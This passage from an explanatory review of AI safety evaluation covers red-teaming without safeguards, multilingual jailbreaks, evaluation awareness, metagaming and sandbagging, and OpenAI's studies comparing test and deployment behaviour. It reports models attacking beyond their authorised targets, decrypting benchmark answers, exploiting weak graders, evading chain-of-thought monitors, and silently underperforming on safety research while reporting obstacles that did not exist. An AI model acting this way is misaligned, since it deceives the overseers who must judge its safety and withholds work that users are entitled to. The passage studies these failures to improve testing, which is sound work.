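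Evaluators have good reason to switch the classifiers off, because if an attack fails with them on, it may be unclear whether the model lacked the skill, did not attempt the attack or was blocked by the safeguard. OpenAI explained that AISI disabled them in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying capability. The 29.2% therefore applies to the model under the test conditions. It does not estimate how often Astra attacks outside targets when customers use it, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

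OpenAI made a similar point after the earlier AISI test, in which models had acted against real outsiders. A spokesperson said that the tests had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This is a fair objection to using the results to make claims about the product. But it does not show that the product is safe, because that depends on safeguards the test did not examine.

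Even the comparison between the models depends on the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, not Astra, went beyond its authorised target. One possible reason is that Astra often asked AISI for permission to attack and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. The older models never asked, so they never got that reply. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

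A test without safeguards is most useful for showing what a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the network had no security staff responding to alarms, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

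*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should test their models with and without safeguards and publish both results. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%.

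On the knowledge test alone, o1 and GPT-4o would have looked equally dangerous. o1 would also have looked as safe as Gemini if only refusals had been tested, even though someone who got past o1's safeguards would get more knowledge from it than from Gemini.

### A thorough search in the wrong place

A red team's threat model sets out the harms, attackers and situations the team will consider. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts that automated attackers search within a threat model faster and more cheaply than people, but argues that they cannot detect what it leaves out. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system.

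Cryptographers had a similar problem. For about two decades, academics judged the security of a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals had exploited faulty implementations, mistakes in deployment and weaknesses in human procedures, but had almost never broken the mathematics.

One report in Anthropic's bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked only because of a mistake in the software around the classifiers. Participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a break of the classifiers, which is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but it was a break for anyone relying on the whole system.

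Gaikwad also uses examples from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

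Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, for a coverage gap by giving it 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the 75 English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%). The 375 answers are not independent because they come from the same 75 requests. But even if the five translations of each request always gave the same result, the comparison would be about 7 unsafe answers in 75 against none, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

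The cause is less certain. Another model labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked the labels, so errors in translation or grading may explain some of the difference. Gaikwad presents the test as an existence proof and advises against relying on any single percentage.

Developers might close such gaps after release by fixing the failures that users report. Gaikwad agrees that this helps, and points out that a 2023 study of GPT-4 found a 79% jailbreak rate in a multilingual test. That study used a different model and method, so the fall to 9.3% has the same weakness as other comparisons of attack success rates. Gaikwad's main reply is that databases of AI incidents rely heavily on English-language news. Developers are less likely to hear about harm to people whose experiences never appear there, however quickly they fix the problems they know about.

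Gaikwad names several findings that would count against this argument. One would be that an automated attacker working only from an English-centred list of harms found harms specific to other countries as often as evaluators from those countries did. The Llama test used a translated English list and no local evaluators, so it does not settle that question. But it shows that automation can find some of the missing failures once a person has thought to change the language.

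## Models that recognise a test: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models

A red team can miss a failure because nobody thought to look for it. A test can also miss a failure because the model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The term means only that the model's words or internal activity distinguish test conditions from real ones, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

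The problem became hard to ignore in September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and quoted one of its replies to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In the system card, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic counted such remarks in about 13% of the conversations in which another model, acting as an automated auditor, tried to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also misbehaved less in tests than its predecessors, so Anthropic needed to know how much of that improvement depended on the model recognising the tests.

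### Suppressing the recognition

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, its activations. Researchers can compare the activations for text that resembles a test with those for text that resembles real use. The average difference gives a direction, v. To weaken the model's representation of "this is a test" while it runs, they replace each activation h with

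h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic suppressed representations of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated its tests. The model sometimes behaved moderately worse, but still no worse than earlier Anthropic models. Recognition therefore seems to account for part of the good record, though not for the whole improvement.

Comparing the conversations in which the model mentioned a test with the rest would have given much weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators run 100 crude scenarios and 100 subtle ones, and the model recognises 90 of the crude ones and 10 of the subtle ones as tests. It never misbehaves in the crude scenarios, because the bait is too obvious, but it misbehaves in 10% of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them. The model then misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it recognises and 9% of those it does not. Recognition appears to cut misbehaviour by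 a factor of nine, but it has no effect. If researchers suppressed recognition, the model would still misbehave in 10 of the 200 scenarios. An intervention leaves the scenarios unchanged, so differences between them cannot explain a change in the result.

The intervention may change more than test recognition, because the direction that separates tests from real use may also represent whether a story is fictional or a request is suspicious. Suppressing it might then make the model comply with more harmful requests even if recognising tests had no effect on its behaviour. A large shift in the activations can also damage the model's reasoning in general. Researchers can check for this damage by shifting the activations equally far in random directions and by testing the altered model on ordinary tasks. The experiment may also understate the effect of recognition, because some recognition may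 survive the suppression.

### Recognising, saying, guessing and acting

"Evaluation awareness" can refer to four different things, and evidence of one is often weak evidence of another.

| What the model does | How researchers can detect it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a test | Examine its activations | Whether it mentions the test |
| Says so | Read its answers and written reasoning | Whether it knows what the test measures |
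| Guesses what the test measures | Read its reasoning; change what the test appears to reward | Whether the guess is right and affects its behaviour |
| Acts on the guess | Change the recognition or the incentive and compare its behaviour | How it would act in real use |

The effect on a test result depends mainly on the last row. Let r be the share of test runs that the model recognises, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b₂ its rate in the runs it takes to be real. Then

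measured rate = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, recognition does not affect the measured rate, however common it is. If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, b₂ is the measured rate divided by 1 − r. A measured rate of 1% then means that the model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it takes to be real if it recognises half the tests, and in all of them if it recognises 99% of the tests.

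Anthropic's figures for its newest models do not supply these quantities. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A transcript counted only if it scored 6 or more, which required a link between the model's recognition of the test and a concrete choice it made. The 43% therefore covers only transcripts in which the model both recognised the test and acted on that recognition.

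As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model might turn down a bribe because it suspects a trap, or accept one because it thinks the scene is fictional. Both would add to the 43%, but the first would make the model look safer than it is and the second more dangerous. Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which would make b₁ and b₂ equal. Checking whether Claude does so requires estimating the difference between them.

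### Metagaming

Searching a model's reasoning for the words "this is a test" will miss many relevant passages. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story. For example, a model metagames when it considers how a grader will score its answer or whether anyone will check its work. The term comes from tabletop games, where players may use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it.

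A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. In one of OpenAI's environments, the instructions forbade the model to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway but decided not to because somebody might inspect the conversation. The same reasoning would restrain it in real use only where it expected an inspection. A model can also do this while being wrong about what a test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and follow the instructions.

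OpenAI traced the growth of this habit in o3, a model it released in 2025. The researchers studied a stage of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage, though it had not trained on any such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In one environment, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

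In both versions of one experiment, the researchers told the model that it was in a test. In the first, a score above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the second, a score below it would. The model's reasoning about the test increased during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. The two versions were nearly identical, so the difference cannot come from one looking more artificial.

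Behaviour did not reliably get better or worse as metagaming increased. In another environment, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. As training continued, the model reasoned about oversight more and more but took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the beginning.

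### Silence as evidence

In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming in the model's reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after all its training, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had learned not to put its metagaming into words. Only the first explanation would give much reason to expect the rate of misaligned actions to stay this low when the model believes nobody is watching.

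*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might explain some of the fall. OpenAI also found that o3's remarks about tests of its alignment affected how often it misbehaved.

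A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, records only part of the computation behind its answer. A model may recognise a familiar style of prompt with so little computation that it doesn't need to write anything down. When models do write about oversight, they may use unexpected words. OpenAI found o3 referring to "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and using "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for nearly anything connected with AI safety or testing. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts by hand. Training a model not to express such thoughts could make the problem worse by teaching it to hide them.

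Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model it released in October 2025. The tests tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often said that these scenarios were tests. Because the suite consisted of many similar versions of three stories, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, and did not trust its behaviour there as a guide to how it would act in real emergencies.

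OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in his newsletter thezvi, also points out that the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. The better a model can control what its written reasoning reveals, the less reliably a count of visible signs measures how often it recognises a test, so a fall in the count would no longer be very reassuring. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course, but the two findings do not establish that.

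### One line about a benchmark

Evaluators who cannot alter a model's activations can still change what they tell it about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment built to elicit cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

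Four days earlier, peralice had posted about how models often go on cheating even when a test is obvious. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first exception. The result is very tentative, as its author says. The work took a couple of days and, because such runs are expensive, covered only one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in the earlier experiments. The line reveals both that there is a test and that the test measures behaviour, so the model has less to guess, and the line may also work partly as a reminder to behave well. Comparing it with a line that asked for good behaviour but mentioned no benchmark would help to separate these effects.

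The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". The author changed the title after a reader, Tim Hua, explained in a comment that this description might not be true. The post still gives the same two rates, but the correction concerns how to interpret the model's behaviour. A large response to an explicit announcement does not show that a model suspects a test when nobody has announced one.

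Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 does notice some tests unaided. On a set of honeypots that the author's group is developing, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In some of the runs that graders had marked as cheating, it had also misreported the numbers in its own code. The author then gave it an ordinary programming task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The task's grading happened to have flaws, and the model exploited them. The author tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, its low cheating rate on the honeypots reflects how it treats obvious bait more than how honest it is. However, one ordinary task is very little evidence for that view.

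### Sandbagging

Recognising a benchmark can also raise a model's score. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, lowers the score. A score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high when a company releases a model because it did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

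The final version of o3 sometimes did this in OpenAI's experiment with the deployment threshold. Between the end of capability training and the model's release, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples in the version of the experiment that punished high scores. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. This is fairly direct evidence, because the researchers controlled the incentive and could read some of the model's reasoning.

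Sandbagging is much harder to identify from a disappointing score alone. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well. But the evaluators used different tests, and differences in questions and set-up can also produce conflicting results. Varying the apparent consequences of a high score, as OpenAI did with o3, would be a better way to check for sandbagging.

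In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on safety research than on similar research into AI capabilities, often without telling the user. Researchers had noticed in August that the model was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on measuring sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched models. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in thezvi. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives further details in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

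OpenAI tested the researchers' suspicion with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, which made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. A hidden rubric listed the items a complete solution would contain. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially as well on both, which suggests the two versions were equally difficult.

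OpenAI then excluded certain runs to see which of them accounted for the gap, as IT之家 reports.

| Runs left out | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore remained after OpenAI had removed every run in which the model openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back. The remaining gap counts as sandbagging only if it was deliberate, and the written reasoning does not settle whether it was. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt but does not prove that doubt caused it. Doubts may be more common in the kinds of run where Astra does worse for some other reason.

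OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggested that safety research resembles requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to make them refuse outright. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get past safeguards. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would say it did not want to help. Both could be right, since a model that holds back for a harmless reason may still mislead the person relying on its work.

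A more alarming explanation is that Astra is trying to obstruct safety research. OpenAI searched many of the model's reasoning records and found no sign of a plan to do so, or to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its deployment. But it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The model's training offers some clues to the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in certain tests one of the graders used in that training scored covert underperformance above both refusal and full effort. OpenAI also traced some invented restrictions to a particular set of training examples. When it subtracted the changes those examples had made to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the gap disappeared. This intervention was broad and may have removed other things too, and further experiments did not show that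 the examples alone were responsible.

Astra did not have to recognise a test to do any of this. In employees' everyday work, OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. This behaviour can also undermine evaluations of other models, because researchers use models to write tests and search for failures. If the searching model silently leaves out the most promising attack, the search is less likely to find a flaw than its designers believe.

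### The worst case in symbols

Srivastava's theorem gives a minimum for how far evaluators who see only inputs and outputs can misjudge a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Their aim is to estimate the model's deployment risk, the average harm per prompt in real use on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may be a safe one or an unsafe one that misbehaves only on certain "trigger" inputs. Whatever method the evaluators use, their average error for at least one of these two models is no smaller than

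(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of test prompts, which the evaluators draw independently at random.
- ε is the largest share of test prompts that can be triggers. For a model that misbehaves only when it takes a prompt to be real, it is the share of test prompts that pass for real ones, or 1 − r.
- δ is the smallest share of prompts in deployment that can be triggers.
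- L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others.

The proof has three steps. First, a test prompt can distinguish the two models only if it is a trigger, so there is a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m that all m prompts give the evaluators no information about which model they face. Second, the deployment risks of the two models differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. Third, evaluators who have no such information and are equally likely to face either model will put their estimate on the wrong side half the time. Multiplying δL/2 by one half and by (1 − ε)^m gives the bound.

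Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 is a trigger, that half of the prompts in deployment are, and that L is 0.8. If the safe model does no harm, the unsafe one has a deployment risk of 0.4. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the bound is

(0.5 × 0.8 / 4) × 0.999^520 ≈ 0.1 × 0.594 ≈ 0.059

This figure understates the difficulty. Evaluators who see no bad behaviour must give both models the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe model but 0.4 too low for the unsafe one. The best compromise is about 0.15, with an average error of about 0.15 for either model. With 2,996 prompts, the evaluators would have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger, and the bound would fall to 0.005.

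The theorem assumes that the unsafe model's outputs are indistinguishable from the safe model's on every input that is not a trigger. Real models may not meet this assumption. If a model's outputs mention the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did, evaluators have a warning even while the model behaves well. The theorem also assumes that evaluators see only outputs. Evaluators who can read a model's activations may be able to detect recognition directly, and Srivastava calculates how many samples they would need. With a detector that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, about 62,000 samples each from testing and deployment would be enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But someone has to establish that the detector is right 90% of the time, which is difficult if the model's outputs never mention what it has recognised.

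The bound is also large only if the model recognises nearly every test. If it recognises 90% of prompts, ε is 0.1, and the chance that it recognises all of 50 independent prompts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the model always misbehaved when it took a prompt to be real, these tests would almost certainly reveal the bad behaviour, though the measured failure rate would still be far too low. If the 50 prompts were instead versions of only three stories, and the model recognised either every version of a story or none, the chance of it recognising all 50 would be 0.9^3, or 73%. Evaluators can lower that chance by writing more varied tests, and can raise ε by building tests from real conversations. If test prompts were as likely to be triggers as those in deployment, ε would equal δ, and in the example above ten independent prompts would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one trigger.

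## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in use: OpenAI's studies of 2026

Evaluators can find out how far a test misrepresents a model by comparing its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in deployment. Few people can do this, because the companies that run the models hold most of the records of their use. OpenAI did so in two studies in 2026. In one, researchers compared six models' results on a safety test with their behaviour in real programming work. In the other, they replayed old conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would misbehave after release, and later checked the forecasts.

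### Six models and their response to warnings

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out unused files, and in one folder it finds a note saying that the payroll system depends on them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied choices of this kind. In their test, agents work through long tasks and come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. An agent succeeds if it respects the warning. For comparison, the researchers took moments from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, at which the models had faced a similar choice in real work. The gap is the difference between the two success rates:

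gap = success rate in deployment − success rate in the test

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly when it believes nobody is checking.

Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But Hsu and Arnesen think that recognising a test mattered less than how the model interpreted its purpose. In some attempts, the model mistook it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that an agent will read. A model that makes this mistake has a reason to ignore the warning, because ignoring planted instructions is how to pass a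 prompt injection test. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when the model identified the right objective and 22.8% when it guessed prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

These rates could be misleading, because a vague note from an unknown colleague might look like an injection and also be easy to dismiss for other reasons. The wrong guess would then not be the cause of the failure. So Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment in which they told the agents different things about the test. Telling them it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. In the experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, therefore, saying that the benchmark measured behaviour may have mattered more than mentioning a benchmark.

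The experiment shows that a model's belief about the objective can change its test score, but it does not show how much of the gap such beliefs explain. Designers of safety tests look for difficult moments, whereas many real warnings are probably easy to respect. If the test cases were harder on average, models would score lower on them even if they never noticed they were being tested. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. They also found that the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain that pattern, although six models are too few to establish it firmly.

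OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to respect warnings more often in real work. Similarly, when ImageNet was rebuilt, the scores changed but the models kept their order. In OpenAI's study, the order on the test is only a rough guide to the order in real work, because the gap between a model's test score and the share of warnings it respects in real work differs by as much as 27 points from model to model. If a model that scored 60% on the test had the smallest gap and one that scored 45% had the largest, they would respect about 70% and 82% of warnings in real work, reversing their ranking.

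A company that used these test scores to predict behaviour in use would have expected more misbehaviour than it got. Overestimating misbehaviour is the safer error when deciding on a release. It is more harmful when the company uses the test to measure progress, because a new model could score better just by guessing the objective correctly more often, without treating real warnings any differently.

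### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoided invented scenarios and started from real conversations. Their method, published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
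2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for deployment.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the rates.

Hateful content is one example. In deployment, GPT-5.2 produced it in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. Having GPT-5.4 continue the old conversations gave a forecast of 25.1, and the rate after release was 39.0. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6, but it correctly predicted an increase and was closer than assuming no change.

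The main trial of the method covered 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first was the previous model's rate of each misbehaviour in deployment. The second came from Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI had built from real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The test covered nine of the 20 categories, all concerning disallowed content, and the researchers used data from three earlier models to convert its scores into rates.

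| Simpler forecast | Simulation closer, all categories | Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Where it changed by less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

The third column makes the simulation look better than it should, because it covers only the categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. In those categories the previous model's rate was by definition a poor forecast, so it was easy to beat. Even then, if each comparison were a coin toss, the simulation would win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time, and all four of the others about 6% of the time.

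Before looking at any outcomes, the researchers registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rate over all 20 categories together. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made "no change" a good guess, and that the simulation seems to have a constant bias, which matters most when the real change is small. The simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts overall (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that result as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

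The researchers had also improved the simulation between the release of GPT-5.4 in March and their final forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced those forecasts. However, the company did not have the final forecasts when it decided to release the model. It had forecasts from 6 March, which were also closer to the outcomes than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories.

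The simulation was more convincing at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. In one case, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, but the rate of such content in deployment fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast 15.9. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not register a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

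### A 21-fold error and its cause

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, and they estimate that with a perfect environment the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect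 that the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected it. That is encouraging, but nobody can be sure the correction works until the company has checked forecasts for later releases.

Comparing the forecast with the measurement after release would not reveal errors common to both, and the same graders produce both. To identify deceptive behaviour, the graders depend on the model's written reasoning to show what it intended. If a future model stopped revealing its intentions there, the graders would miss the deception both times, and the forecast would match the measurement although both were too low.

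### Recognition in replayed conversations

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs a model can use to recognise a test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six traditional sets of tests. The model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users who were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork.

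The model's reasoning followed the same pattern, with metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 62% and 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests. These comparisons used GPT-5.2 to continue its own conversations, which is probably the easiest case, because a new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

### What a replay cannot reach

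A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A larger sample helps, but catastrophic failures may be even rarer. Williams and colleagues recommend other methods for them.

After the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI audited about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the auditor would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, an assumption supported by one positive control. In a retrospective test, the auditor found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the same auditor might miss a subtler behaviour.

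Old conversations also contain only what people asked the old model to do. If a new model can work unattended for a day, its users will give it jobs they would not have given its predecessor, and a replay cannot include those jobs. The sample also left out ChatGPT business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Within the sample, the rate of misbehaviour for the median category varied more over the life of a single model than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) may account for some of this variation, and the researchers now think it better to sample only the most recent conversations.

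Agents are the hardest to simulate. A single programming task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They gave the simulating model aids such as the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses.

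To check the results, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still detect a difference that GPT-5.4 missed. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, even one built from real conversations.

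### The extrapolator's circle

Both studies face a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, called the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists give a substance to animals to learn whether it is poisonous to humans. The result is informative only if the animal responds as humans do, but to know that, it seems, they would already have to know how humans respond, and then they would not need the animal. In the same way, a test of GPT-5.4 predicts its behaviour in deployment only if the two are related in a known way, and the obvious way to learn how they are related is to observe the deployment that the test was supposed to predict.

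Steel's solution is to show that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers can study how rat, mouse and human liver cells process it to find out which animal is the better model for humans, without giving anyone the poison. They need to compare only the stages at which the species are likely to differ.

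Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in language model research are questions about the limits of extrapolation. OpenAI's researchers did something like Steel's comparison of stages. Hsu and Arnesen identified one difference between testing and deployment, the model's guess about what is being measured, and showed that changing that guess changes the outcome. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of old conversations from that of an imperfect environment. Knowing where a test differs from its target gives a better basis for trusting the rest of the comparison, even for a model that nobody has used yet.

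Calibration is a more direct approach. Evaluators record both the test score and the real rate for models that a company has already released, work out how the two are related, and apply that relationship to the next model. The Challenging Prompts forecasts used exactly this method. For each category, the researchers fitted a line

log(rate in deployment) = α × log(share of test prompts failed) + β

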